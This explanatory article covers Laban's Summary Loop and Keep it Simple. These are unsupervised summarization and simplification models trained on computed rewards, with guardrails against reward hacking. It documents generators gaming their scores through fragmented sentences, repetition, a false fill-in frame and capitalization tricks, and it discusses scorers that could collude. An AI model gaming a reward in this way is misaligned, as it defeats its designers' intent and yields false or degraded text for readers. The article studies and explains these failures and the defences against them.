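# Philippe Laban's guardrails against reward exploitation in The Summary Loop and Keep it Simple

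## Training text generators without example texts

Summarization and simplification are standard tasks in natural language processing. A summarizer cuts a document down to its main points, while a simplifier keeps nearly all of the content and puts it in easier words and sentences. Between 2019 and 2021 Philippe Laban, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, trained neural networks to do both with news articles, without using any finished summaries or simplifications as examples. He and his co-authors wrote formulas to score the generated text and trained the networks to raise that score, called the reward. The networks sometimes reached high scores with bad text, so the researchers added simple rules, which they called guardrails, that cut the reward whenever a known fault appeared.

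Laban's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Text Generation and its Application to News Interfaces* (2021), brings the two projects together. Marti Hearst and John Canny supervised his doctorate, and Laban credits Canny with the question behind the first project: "what would it look like to train a summarization model without any examples?" Laban did part of that work as an intern at Bloomberg in the summer of 2019, with Andrew Hsi as his mentor, and it became *The Summary Loop* (2020), by Laban, Hsi and colleagues. He then worked with Tobias Schnabel and Paul Bennett of Microsoft for a year to apply the method to simplification, which led to *Keep it Simple* (2021), by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues. Hearst co-wrote both papers, and Canny co-wrote the first.

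### Learning from pairs, and doing without them

The usual way to train a summarizer needs pairs: an article, and a summary that a person wrote for it. The network reads the article and predicts the human summary one word at a time. At each position it sees the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written there itself, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct next word. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For an article $x$ and a human summary $y^*$ of $n$ words, training minimizes

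$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

which shrinks as the network comes to expect the words the person chose.

News summarization already had large sets of articles paired with summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had 287,113 such pairs from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. For simplification, Laban and colleagues knew of no large, high-quality public dataset. WikiLarge offered 300,000 sentence pairs drawn from Simple Wikipedia, but earlier researchers had raised doubts about the quality of that source. Laban and colleagues preferred Newsela, a project in which educators rewrite news articles for different school grades. Its public release held 1,911 groups of articles, and a rough alignment of those gave 40,000 pairs of paragraphs four grade levels apart. Their own generator learned without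 these pairs, but its reward relied on them slightly, because they used them to set some of its constants. They also used the pairs to train a rival model for comparison.

Pairs have a second drawback that more data does not fix. Two people will summarize the same article quite differently, and both summaries may be good. Teacher forcing treats one of them as the correct answer and counts every difference from it as an error. It also gives the network no practice at continuing from its own words, as it must after training, so early mistakes lead to later ones.

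Laban instead defined a good output and rewarded whatever fit the definition. *The Summary Loop* defines a summary as a brief and fluent text that covers the document's main points, so each of those properties needs a measurement or a limit. A program must be able to compute the measurements without a human-written text to compare against, and they must be fast enough for one machine to score several hundred texts a minute, because reinforcement learning needs many scores.

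Two existing language models made this feasible. GPT-2, from OpenAI, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. BERT, from Google, fills in blanked-out words using the context on both sides. Both had already learned English from large amounts of ordinary text, so the generator, a copy of GPT-2, could write passable sentences before it received its first reward. The Summary Loop and Keep it Simple call the method unsupervised, meaning that the generator trains without task examples.

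### When the yardstick became the reward

Researchers already had an automatic measure of summary quality, ROUGE, and it was the obvious reward to try. It is based on the word overlap between a generated summary and a human reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. The usual score balances the share of the generated summary that matches the reference against the share of the reference that appears in the summary.

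ROUGE can score a meaningless string of words above a good paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "Chile will not host the summit". The scrambled "summit host Chile not the" gets a ROUGE-1 of 91 out of 100 because all five of its words appear in the reference. "Santiago has cancelled the meeting" is a fair paraphrase but gets 18, because only "the" matches. Both get zero on ROUGE-2. ROUGE agrees reasonably well with human judgment on real summaries, but the people and systems that produced those summaries weren't optimizing the score word by word.

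Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce Research first trained a network on pairs of articles and summaries, then continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward. For comparison, they trained another version on both objectives at once. Five human raters scored each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
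|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The middle row is the relevant one for Laban's work. That network started out readable, and reward training raised its ROUGE score by nearly three points but lowered its readability score by more than two and a half. In a post for Salesforce, Paulus, Xiong and Socher called the output of their highest-scoring models "barely-readable summaries".

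Laban, Canny and colleagues (2020) showed one of these summaries in *Summary Loop*, the slides for their conference talk, to explain why they had not simply optimized ROUGE. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a Grand Prix in Bahrain. The summary opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the summary from the network trained on pairs alone. The fragments match words in the human reference, which has a sentence that begins with "Lewis Hamilton has" and mentions "every race this season", and ROUGE doesn't penalize a sentence for stopping after its verb. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, their summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

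Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, was to combine the reward with teacher forcing. Training on human summaries kept the language readable while the reward shaped the content. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) kept the same mixture for the same reason when they used richer rewards in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*. Laban could not use it because it requires human summaries, which his project had ruled out. To keep his texts readable, he had to rely on what GPT-2 had already learned or on the reward itself.

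### Self-critical sequence training

A text generator receives its reward only when the text is complete, and each word is a discrete choice, so the score has no gradient to follow back to the network's parameters. Paulus and colleagues, and later Laban in *The Summary Loop*, used self-critical sequence training (SCST). Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues developed SCST at IBM for image captioning and described it in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). Image captioning now has newer algorithms, as *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) illustrates, but SCST shaped the model's behavior in *The Summary Loop*, and *Keep it Simple* extends it.

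One round of training on one document goes like this:

1. The generator writes a greedy text, taking the most probable word at every step.
2. It writes a second text by sampling, which means drawing each word at random according to the probabilities, so that less likely words get their turn.
3. The reward function scores both texts, giving $R_{\text{greedy}}$ and $R_{\text{sampled}}$.
4. An update to the network's weights lowers the loss

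$$L = (R_{\text{greedy}} - R_{\text{sampled}}) \sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, D)$$

where the $w_i$ are the words of the sampled text and $D$ is the document. The greedy text contributes only its score. It serves as the bar to clear, and a sensible one, since greedy writing is what the system would produce if training stopped at that moment. Without some such bar the updates are very noisy. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate one, and SCST gets it for the price of writing one more text.

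Suppose the greedy text scores 0.50 and the sampled text scores 0.70. For simplicity, suppose also that the sampled text has only three words, to which the generator gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their logarithms add up to about −4.61, so the loss is (0.50 − 0.70) × (−4.61), or about 0.92. Making those three words more probable lowers the loss, because it brings their logarithms closer to zero. If an update raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum becomes −3.32 and the loss falls to 0.66. If the sampled text had scored 0.30 instead, the difference in scores would be positive, and training would make its words less probable. If both texts had scored 0.50, the loss would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the document. *Keep it Simple* later set out to reduce this waste.

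The loss contains the rewards of the two texts but no information about how the texts earned them. Suppose the sampled text was the worse of the two and scored 0.70 because of a quirk that the scoring formula overrates, such as a run of clipped half-sentences. The calculation is the same, so training still makes every word of the text more probable, including those that form the quirk. Later samples then contain the quirk more often and again outscore the greedy text. Eventually the quirk becomes probable enough to appear in the greedy text, which raises the baseline to 0.70. A decent text that still earns 0.50 now falls short by 0.20, and training makes it less probable. All this can happen without the generator recognizing the flaw, as long as it produces the quirk once or twice while sampling.

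Rennie and colleagues had this problem in their captioning work. Their reward was a version of CIDEr, which scores a caption by comparing it with human captions, and it already included safeguards against gaming. At first they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the scoring, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" soon accounted for most of the gains in reward. When they counted the marker as a word, incomplete captions lost much of their reward and the problem disappeared. A small change to the scoring can therefore completely fix a fault, at least one that someone has already noticed.

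In *The Summary Loop*, Laban and colleagues froze the scoring models because they reasoned that if the scorers kept learning alongside the generator, the models could "coordinate and cheat".

### Reward exploitation and guardrails

Reward exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means scoring high on a reward without doing what its designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes. The paper names Goodhart's law as one cause. A measure can track the real goal well but stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for the measure, as happened with ROUGE in the Salesforce experiment.

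*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which a system behaves badly in ways the reward function scores highly, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Laban's generators could only write text, which was scored by frozen or separately trained models, so all their failures were reward gaming.

A year after *Keep it Simple*, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave a formal definition. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, and proves that this almost never holds. Across all possible randomized ways of behaving, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, meaning it rewards every behavior equally. The theorem is less restrictive in practice,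 because training visits only some of those behaviors and the paper finds useful exceptions for limited sets. Still, it makes it unlikely that a better formula for scoring writing would have closed every loophole by itself.

Laban and his co-authors wrote of "pathological" behavior and "shortcuts" rather than using this vocabulary, and treated both as an engineering nuisance in language processing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue". The problem persists in newer models, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures it in language models that run code and edit files.

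The common meaning of "guardrail" has shifted, and the word now usually refers to a filter around a finished product. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technology in AI, describes guardrails as intermediaries that screen what users send to a trained model and what it returns. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests one that checks requests before the model answers and can check the answers before delivery. Such a filter blocks particular texts without changing the model.

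In Laban's papers, a guardrail is a yes-or-no rule applied during training. It checks a generated text for one known fault and, if it finds it, cuts the reward, by a fixed penalty in *The Summary Loop* and to zero in *Keep it Simple*. The text then tends to lose the comparison in SCST, and the generator produces fewer texts like it. Paulus and colleagues prevented repetition during generation, by setting to zero the probability of any word that would repeat a three-word sequence. *The Summary Loop* instead penalizes repetition only during training, so its finished generator has no such block and avoids repeating itself to the extent that it has learned to.

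## The Summary Loop: an added reward and three penalties

Laban and colleagues' running example is a CNN article from 30 October 2019. It reported that Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera, had cancelled two international summits, the APEC economic forum and the COP25 climate conference, after two weeks of protests.

In each round of the Summary Loop, the generator reads an article and writes a summary within a fixed number of words. A program blanks out the article's most characteristic words, and a second network predicts them using the summary. The coverage score depends on how well it does this. A third network scores how naturally the summary reads. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, and self-critical sequence training (SCST) uses it to adjust the generator. Brevity is enforced by the word limit rather than the reward, and Laban and colleagues trained a separate generator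 for each limit.

### Filling in the blanks

The program chooses the words to blank out by their tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This number is high for words that occur often in one document but in few others. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w) = c_w \times \log \frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $c_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the article, $N$ is the number of documents in a reference collection, and $n_w$ is the number of those that contain the word. "The" occurs in practically every document, so its logarithm is zero and so is its score. If "Chile" occurs five times in the article and in 50 of 5,000 reference documents, it scores 5 × log 100, or about 23. If "country" occurs twice in the article and in half the collection, it scores about 1.4.

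Laban and colleagues used 5,000 randomly chosen news articles as the collection and blanked out the 15 highest-scoring words of each article. Too many blanks make the task impossible, while too few do little to encourage the generator to include much content in its summary. Generators trained with 10, 12 or 20 blanked-out words produced similar results. The choice of words can also influence what the summaries include. For financial documents, Laban and colleagues suggest blanking out every number to encourage the generator to include them.

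The program removes every occurrence of a chosen word, because a copy left elsewhere in the article could reveal the answer. In the Chilean article, it removes "protests", "canceled" and the president's title, and part of the first sentence becomes "will no longer ____ two major international ____".

The coverage model, which fills the blanks, is a version of BERT. It receives the summary, a separator and the blanked-out article, and predicts a word for each blank. BERT had already learned to restore randomly hidden words, but Laban and colleagues trained it further on this task. That required summaries, and they had ruled out human-written ones, so they used the first 50 words of each article. This is a reasonable substitute because news articles usually open with their main points. The training took about five hours on one graphics card.

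Only the exact word counts as correct. In an illustration from Laban's thesis, the model fills in "rocked" where the article describes a country "paralyzed" by protests, and gets no credit for the near miss.

Some blanks are easy to fill without any summary. If "Chile" is still visible in the article, "Santiago" is a good guess for a blank near the word "capital". The Chilean article also has the phrase "later this ____", which hardly anyone would need help to complete. On average, the coverage model restored a fraction of 0.334 of the blanks when Laban and colleagues gave it an empty summary. They subtract these free points separately for each article:

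$$\text{Coverage}(D,S) = \text{Raw}(D,S) - \text{Raw}(D,\text{empty})$$

Here $\text{Raw}$ is the fraction of blanks that the model restores correctly, $D$ is the document and $S$ is the summary. The result is how much the summary increases that fraction.

The subtraction makes scores easier to interpret and to compare across articles. The formulas imply, however, that it does not affect training, because SCST compares two summaries of the same article, and subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves their difference unchanged.

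Laban and colleagues examined what the score measures by applying it to headlines, human-written summaries from two news collections (Newsroom and CNN/Daily Mail), and article openings of about the same length.

| Text used as the summary | Average words | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 9.6 | 0.144 |
| First 10 words of the article | 10 | 0.094 |
| Newsroom summary | 23.4 | 0.191 |
| First 24 words of the article | 24 | 0.203 |
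| CNN/Daily Mail summary | 45.8 | 0.392 |
| First 46 words of the article | 46 | 0.315 |

The human-written texts scored higher on coverage than the article openings at two of the three lengths, even though the coverage model was trained on openings. This is decent evidence that the score reflects content in new wording as well as copied words. The score also tends to rise with length, so a generator without a word limit could raise its coverage by copying more of the article.

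Coverage also rises with length in the three summaries of the Chilean article. With a limit of 10 words, the generator wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", which has a coverage score of 0.22. The 24-word version scores 0.33 and begins "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit". With 45 words, the summary adds that protests had paralyzed the country, and it scores 0.39. None of the three mentions COP25, although the article is about the loss of both summits. The 24-word summary is ungrammatical, yet its coverage score is 50% higher than that of the correct seven-word sentence.

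### Scoring how the text reads

Rewarding coverage alone does not encourage grammatical English. The blanks stand for keywords, so punctuation and words like "the" and "they" don't directly raise the score. A list such as "Chilean president protests canceled hosting APEC COP25 summits" would probably help the coverage model more than a well-formed sentence of the same length.

The fluency score is meant to prevent this. Laban and colleagues took another copy of GPT-2, trained it further on news text, and used it to measure how predictable each summary is:

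$$\text{Fluency}(S) = 1 - \frac{LM(S) - LP_{\text{low}}}{LP_{\text{high}} - LP_{\text{low}}}$$

The Summary Loop introduces $LM(S)$ as the log-probability of the summary, but the formula would then give the most natural text the lowest score. The formula works if $LM(S)$ is the log-perplexity, the term used in the paper's appendix. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives each word, averaged over all words. A low value means the text contains few surprises. The two constants mark the ends of the expected range and bring most scores between 0 and 1. If they were 2 and 6, for example, a summary with a log-perplexity of 3 would score 0.75 and one with 5 would score 0.25.

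Scoring text by how predictable it is can penalize good writing. When Laban and colleagues scored headlines by human journalists, the average was 0.479. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" got 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" got 0.16, although it would read normally to a British football fan. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score favors likely sequences of words, which are not necessarily grammatical, and they suggest adding a separate grammar check.

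The total reward, before any penalty, is

$$R = 5 \times \text{Coverage} + 1 \times \text{Fluency}$$

With these weights, a small gain in coverage can make up for a considerable loss of fluency. If an article has 20 blanks, a summary that restores one more by including another keyword gains 0.05 in coverage and therefore 0.25 in reward, a quarter of the usual fluency range. *Keep it Simple* makes such trades harder by multiplying its scores instead of adding them. Neither score in the Summary Loop measures whether a summary is true, and a sentence that says the opposite of what the article reports can contain nearly all the right keywords.

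### Frozen scorers and two phases of learning

Laban and colleagues trained only the generator during the loop. They froze the coverage and fluency models so that the models could not "coordinate and cheat". They don't describe how the models might cheat, but one way is easy to imagine. If the coverage model kept training on the generator's summaries, it could learn that the word "banana" goes with articles about Chilean politics. The generator could then write "banana" and get credit for "Chilean", "president" and "protests", while a human reader would learn nothing. A fluency model that kept training on the generator's output would come to assign that output a higher probability, however bad it was.

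Freezing the scorers rules out this kind of collusion, but a generator can still learn to exploit the weaknesses a frozen scorer already has.

Laban and colleagues trained the 10-word generator for ten days on a single graphics card. In about the first two days, it learned to copy content from the article, which works well because a journalist's phrases are already fluent and contain the keywords. After that, its fluency stayed roughly level while coverage kept rising, so nearly all the further gain in reward came from choosing content better. By the end, its summaries averaged 9.7 of the 10 words available.

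Laban and colleagues' public code includes a GPT-2 model with "copier" in its file name, which other researchers can use as the starting point for a new generator. Judging by the name, they can probably skip most of the first phase if they do.

### Three faults and three rules

As the reward rose, the generator also learned what Laban and colleagues call pathological strategies. They wrote a guardrail for each of three such strategies. A summary that triggers a guardrail loses 2 points of reward, regardless of severity.

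The first fault is repetition, a common problem in text generators. The fluency score is a weak defense against it, since language models tend to assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared. Laban and colleagues had noticed that three-word sequences seldom repeat within a summary in standard collections, so their no-repetition rule penalizes any summary that repeats one. In one of their published examples, about the British politician Ed Miliband, the first sentence contains "Miliband has hired a US guru" and the second contains "Miliband has hired the firm", so "Miliband has hired" counts as a repeat. The rule is strict, because it penalizes a harmless second mention of a three-word name as heavily as a sentence stuck in a loop.

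The second fault is unfinished sentences. The generator stops when it produces a special end marker or reaches the word limit, and at the limit it is often in the middle of a sentence. The reward encourages this because longer summaries tend to have higher coverage, so the generator tends to fill the space it has. The finish-your-sentence rule penalizes every summary without an end marker. It resembles the change Rennie and colleagues made to their captioning reward when they began counting the marker as a word. The rule checks only for the marker, so a generator could satisfy it by placing the marker after a fragment, and only the fluency score would then count against the fragment.

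The third fault is harder to see because the wording of a single summary doesn't reveal it. One generator began to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the three slots with names and keywords from the article. "Piñera talks with ministers about the protests", for example, is a good headline. Such sentences read well enough and gained a little coverage whatever the article was about, but many were false, because the people in the article had not talked with each other or had talked about something else.

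The no-frame-filling rule therefore compares summaries across articles. It counts which words appear at each position in the last 100 summaries and imposes the penalty if any word occupies the same position in more than half of them. In this case, "talks" triggered it in the second position and "about" in the fifth.

### What a penalty of 2 does

Laban and colleagues don't explain why they set the penalty at 2. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, use its formulas and scores to show how severe the penalty is. On the CNN/Daily Mail test articles, the generator that writes the longest summaries averaged 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency. A summary with these scores earns a reward of 5 × 0.404 + 0.627, or 2.647. If it breaks a rule, the penalty lowers the reward to 0.647.

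Coverage has a weight of 5, so at equal fluency, a summary with a violation needs more than 0.4 of additional coverage to score higher than one without. It would have to double its coverage, which is impossible on a typical article. The coverage model restores about a third of the blanks without a summary, so a summary can add at most 0.666. Even a summary that let the model restore every blank and had a fluency score of 1 would score only 2.33 after the penalty, less than the average summary scores without a penalty.

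Early in training, a penalized summary can still earn a higher reward than a clean one, because the clean one may be poor. Suppose the greedy summary incurs no penalty but has a coverage of 0.05 and a fluency of 0.40, for a reward of 0.65. A sampled summary that repeats itself but has a coverage of 0.40 and a fluency of 0.70 gets 2.70 before the penalty and 0.70 after it. Because its reward is still slightly higher, training makes the sampled summary more probable, including its repetition.

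The penalty has a larger weakness because SCST updates the generator using only the difference between two summaries' scores. Suppose both summaries break the same rule and would otherwise have scored 2.4 and 2.6. The penalty reduces them to 0.4 and 0.6, but the difference is still 0.2, so the penalty cancels out and the generator learns to prefer the better of two faulty summaries. If only the summary with 2.6 breaks the rule, it drops to 0.6 and scores 1.8 below the clean one, which produces an update nine times as strong in the opposite direction. This kind of guardrail can therefore discourage a fault only while some of the generator's greedy or sampled texts are free of it.

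This matters most for frame filling, where one pattern takes over the summaries. The threshold of one half helps because the rule takes effect while many summaries may still be free of the frame. But the published description doesn't specify which summaries then lose points. If every new summary does, the penalty always cancels out and the rule has no effect. The rule works only if it penalizes just the summaries that have the overused word in the usual position, so that a summary with a different structure can score higher. Laban and colleagues probably applied it this way, since they report how many individual summaries broke the rule, and the documentation of their public code describes scoring functions that take one document and one summary at a time.

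## Keep it Simple: a multiplied reward and two pass-or-fail checks

In *Keep it Simple*, a medium-sized GPT-2 rewrites one paragraph at a time. Laban and colleagues wanted its output to be fluent (well-formed English), salient (giving the same information as the original), and simple in both its words and its sentences.

Keep it Simple includes an example from a news paragraph about NASA's Curiosity rover. The trained generator changed "has released a stunning new panorama of the red planet" to "released a huge panorama of Mars". Bad text can easily satisfy some of the aims. An exact copy of the paragraph is fluent and salient, and "Mars is red" is fluent and simple.

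### Multiplying instead of adding

Every part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total is their product:

$$R = \text{Simplicity} \times \text{Fluency} \times \text{Salience} \times \text{Guardrails}$$

The simplicity score is itself the product of a sentence score and a word score. The fluency score also has two parts, which Laban and colleagues presumably multiplied as well. They chose a product because it falls sharply when any one part does.

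Suppose one rewrite gets 0.9 on four of these five scores and 0.1 on the fifth, while a second gets 0.7 on all five. The first has a higher average, 0.74 against 0.70, but a lower product, 0.07 against 0.17.

Multiplying the scores also changes how much lost fluency a gain in coverage can offset. In the Summary Loop, 0.05 more coverage made up for a fall in fluency from 0.80 to 0.55. In a product, raising coverage from 0.60 to 0.65 increases the reward by about 8%, which makes up only for a fall in fluency from 0.80 to about 0.74. As fluency gets worse, each further loss of 0.05 takes a larger gain in coverage to offset, because it is a larger share of the remaining fluency.

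However, the reward gives no guidance once any part reaches zero. A copy that scores 0 on simplicity gets the same total reward as a string of gibberish, although the copy is much closer to a good simplification. The generator learns from a paragraph only if at least one of its attempts scores above zero on every part.

### Simpler by a set amount

The sentence score uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a 1975 readability formula developed for the US Navy. It estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

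$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Laban and colleagues first set a target drop of four grades for every paragraph. They then made the target depend on the starting grade, since an already easy paragraph needs little change. For a starting grade $F$ from 4 up to 12, the target drop is $0.5F - 1.9$, and from 12 upwards it is $0.8F - 5.6$. A paragraph at grade 6 should drop by 1.1 grades, one at grade 10 by 3.1, and one at grade 15 by 6.4. Below grade 4, the target is only 0.1.

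Keep it Simple describes the score as a ramp that measures how close the new grade comes to the target. But its printed pseudocode subtracts the starting grade from the final one, which makes a drop negative, and then compares the result with a positive target. It therefore gives the full score to any simplification, to an unchanged paragraph, and even to a grade 10 paragraph rewritten at grade 13.1. Laban's thesis reprints the pseudocode without a correction. The code used in training was presumably different, because the trained generator lowered the grade of every test paragraph.

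Reversing the subtraction isn't enough to fix the pseudocode, because an unchanged paragraph would still get full marks. Adding an absolute value, as in the paper's formula for word frequency, gives a score that fits the description:

$$S = \left[1 - \frac{|(F_{\text{start}} - F_{\text{end}}) - T|}{T}\right]^+$$

Here $T$ is the target drop, and the plus sign means that negative results count as 0. This formula is a reconstruction, not a published one. It gives a grade 10 paragraph a score of 1 if it ends at grade 6.9, about 0.65 if it ends at grade 8, and 0 if it stays at grade 10 or drops to 3.8 or below. Paragraphs that start below grade 4 would rarely score anything, since a drop of 0.2 already overshoots.

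The grade formula counts words, sentences and syllables but doesn't check whether a sentence makes sense. A 24-word sentence with 36 syllables has a grade of 11.5. Adding a full stop halfway through, even where it breaks the grammar, turns it into two 12-word "sentences" with a grade of 6.8. By the reconstructed formula, that full stop earns 0.78. The other scores have to keep this trick from raising the total reward.

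The word score relies on the fact that common words tend to be easier. Laban and colleagues measured frequency on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8, where "vigorous" has 3.54 and "strong" has 5.23. They took the average frequency of the words that the generator added and subtracted the average of those it removed. The target for this difference, $\Delta Z$, is 0.4:

$$L = \left[1 - \frac{|\Delta Z - 0.4|}{0.4}\right]^+$$

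The score is above zero only when the difference is between 0 and 0.8. If the generator only changes "vigorous" to "strong", the difference is 1.69 and the score is 0, even though a simplifier should make substitutions like this. If it also replaces three other words with words as common as the originals, the average difference falls to 0.42 and the score rises to 0.94. The formula suits paragraphs with many changes better than those with one or two.

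The targets limit how much the generator can gain by exploiting either measure. If more common words always raised the reward, the generator could keep improving its score by replacing specific words with ones like "thing". With a target, it loses reward once it goes too far. It can still reach the target through bad writing, such as the misplaced full stop.

### Keeping the content

Keep it Simple scores salience with the Summary Loop's fill-in-the-blanks test, but blanks out every word except stop words such as "the" and "of", rather than up to 15 keywords. This removes about 40% of the text. The test has more blanks because a reader of a simplified paragraph should be able to recover most of the original.

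In the Curiosity example, the blanks include "panorama", "stunning" and "red planet". The simplified version contains "panorama", and "Mars" is a strong clue to "red planet", but "huge" is a weak clue to "stunning". Good simplifications therefore lose some points for changing words. Human simplifications averaged 0.76, meaning the coverage model restored about three-quarters of the blanks.

The salience score thus rewards copying, while the two simplicity scores discourage it. Dropping a difficult fact may make the text easier to read, but it gives the coverage model less information.

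### A fluency judge that keeps learning

The first part of the fluency score uses a language model to compare the average log-probability per word of the output with that of the original paragraph. The output scores 1 if its average is at least as high as the original's. If its average is lower, the score falls linearly with the gap, reaching 0 at a gap of 1.3. For example, if the original has an average of −3.0 and the output has −3.65, the gap is 0.65 and the score is 0.5.

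*The Summary Loop* measured every text against the same fixed range, which penalized unusual subjects. *Keep it Simple* compares a simplified paragraph full of footballers' names only with its original, which has the same names.

This language model stays fixed during training, and Laban and colleagues observed that the generator could learn to exploit its flaws, for instance by changing capitalization. GPT-2 treats "Mars" and "mars" as different text, so changing the case can alter the probability without improving the sentence.

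They therefore added a second judge, called a discriminator, which learns to tell generated paragraphs from real ones. It is a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and its score is the probability it gives to a paragraph being real. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another learns to detect them. Retraining works as follows:

1. During training, a program collects the generator's outputs with the label 0 and the original paragraphs with the label 1.
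2. When the collection reaches 2,000 texts, a fresh copy of RoBERTa trains on 90% of them for five passes.
3. The program tests the version saved after each pass on the remaining 10%, and the best one becomes the new discriminator.

If the generator starts capitalizing words oddly, only texts labelled 0 will have this pattern, so the next discriminator can learn to recognize it. The generator then earns less reward for using it.

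Unlike the Summary Loop's frozen scorers, the discriminator keeps changing. This doesn't lead to collusion with the generator, because the discriminator is trained to give generated texts low scores. However, a new trick can still earn reward until the next 2,000 texts are complete and the discriminator is updated.

The real paragraphs in the collection are ordinary news, not simplifications. A discriminator could therefore learn that short, plain sentences indicate generated text, which would lower the generator's fluency score for simplifying. *Keep it Simple* doesn't discuss this risk. Human simplifications would have been better examples of real text, but using them would have made the method more dependent on paired data.

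Li, Arase and Crespi (2025) later also found that a model can exploit a fixed reward. In *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, they rewarded a model for using vocabulary at a language learner's level. Within a few training steps, the model was producing only a small set of frequent words that earned the reward. They replaced the fixed reward with one that they recalculated after each pass through the data, so that overused words earned less.

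*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, describes retraining a learned reward model on the generator's new outputs mixed with 10% older data. Laban and colleagues instead reset the discriminator each time and trained it on the latest collection. Once a trick disappears from the generator's writing, the next discriminator's training data contains no examples of it, so the trick could come back.

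### Two guardrails

*Keep it Simple* has two guardrails, one for brevity and one for inaccuracy. Each multiplies the reward by 1 if the text passes and by 0 if it fails.

The brevity guardrail requires the output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original, so the output for a 100-word paragraph must have 60 to 150 words. This prevents the generator from deleting most of the text or padding it. Within the range, length has no direct effect on the reward.

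The inaccuracy guardrail targets invented facts. A program called a named-entity recognizer lists the people, places, organizations and similar items in both texts, and the output fails if it contains one that is missing from the original. This also rejects some accurate changes, such as replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia", which a human editor might do to help readers. Laban and colleagues accepted this because new names in their generators' output were mostly errors.

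Many false statements contain no new names. If an article says that Chile will not host a summit, a version saying that it will passes. So does a sentence that attributes one person's words to another person in the article. The model-sharing site Hugging Face shows sample outputs from the released generator for a paragraph about Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft. One adds that the mission "was designed to test the performance of the country's space fleet". The original doesn't mention this purpose, but the sentence contains no new names.

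Setting the reward to zero is a more dependable penalty than deducting 2 points, as The Summary Loop does. No reward can be lower than 0, so a text that breaks a rule can never score higher than one that passes, however poor the passing text is. But all failing texts get the same score, so the generator earns no extra reward for going from a paragraph full of invented names to one with a single wrong name.

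### What the human simplifications contributed

Laban and colleagues trained the generator on 7 million news articles without simplified versions, but they took several of the reward's constants from the Newsela pairs.

| Part of the reward | Setting | How the Newsela pairs determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence score | Target drop in grade | Lines fitted to the drops in human simplifications |
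| Word score | Rise of 0.4 in frequency | Median rise in human simplifications |
| Language-model score | Zero at a gap of 1.3 | Human simplifications average 0.9 |
| Brevity guardrail | 0.6 to 1.5 times the original | 98% of human simplifications pass |

The generator never trained on the human wording, and this information is only about a dozen numbers. But the generator still learns from them how much human editors simplify, which is a large part of what defines the task. Laban and colleagues also used Newsela for their automatic tests, so they had tuned the reward to the style of simplification they tested on. "Unsupervised" is accurate for how the generator learns, but less so for how its designers chose the reward.

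### Comparing eight attempts

Laban and colleagues found that SCST could waste 30% of their training paragraphs, because the sampled and greedy texts earned similar rewards. Their variant, k-SCST, samples $k$ texts for each paragraph $P$ and compares each with the average reward of the group, $\bar{R}$. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\bar{R} - R_j) \sum_i \log p(w_{j,i} \mid w_{j,1}, \dots, w_{j,i-1}, P)$$

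where $R_j$ is the reward of text $j$ and the $w_{j,i}$ are its words. Suppose four samples earn 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0, the last because it contains a new name. Their average is 0.20.

| Sample | Reward | Difference from average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.20 | Much more probable |
| B | 0.25 | +0.05 | Slightly more probable |
| C | 0.15 | −0.05 | Slightly less probable |
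| D, new name | 0 | −0.20 | Much less probable |

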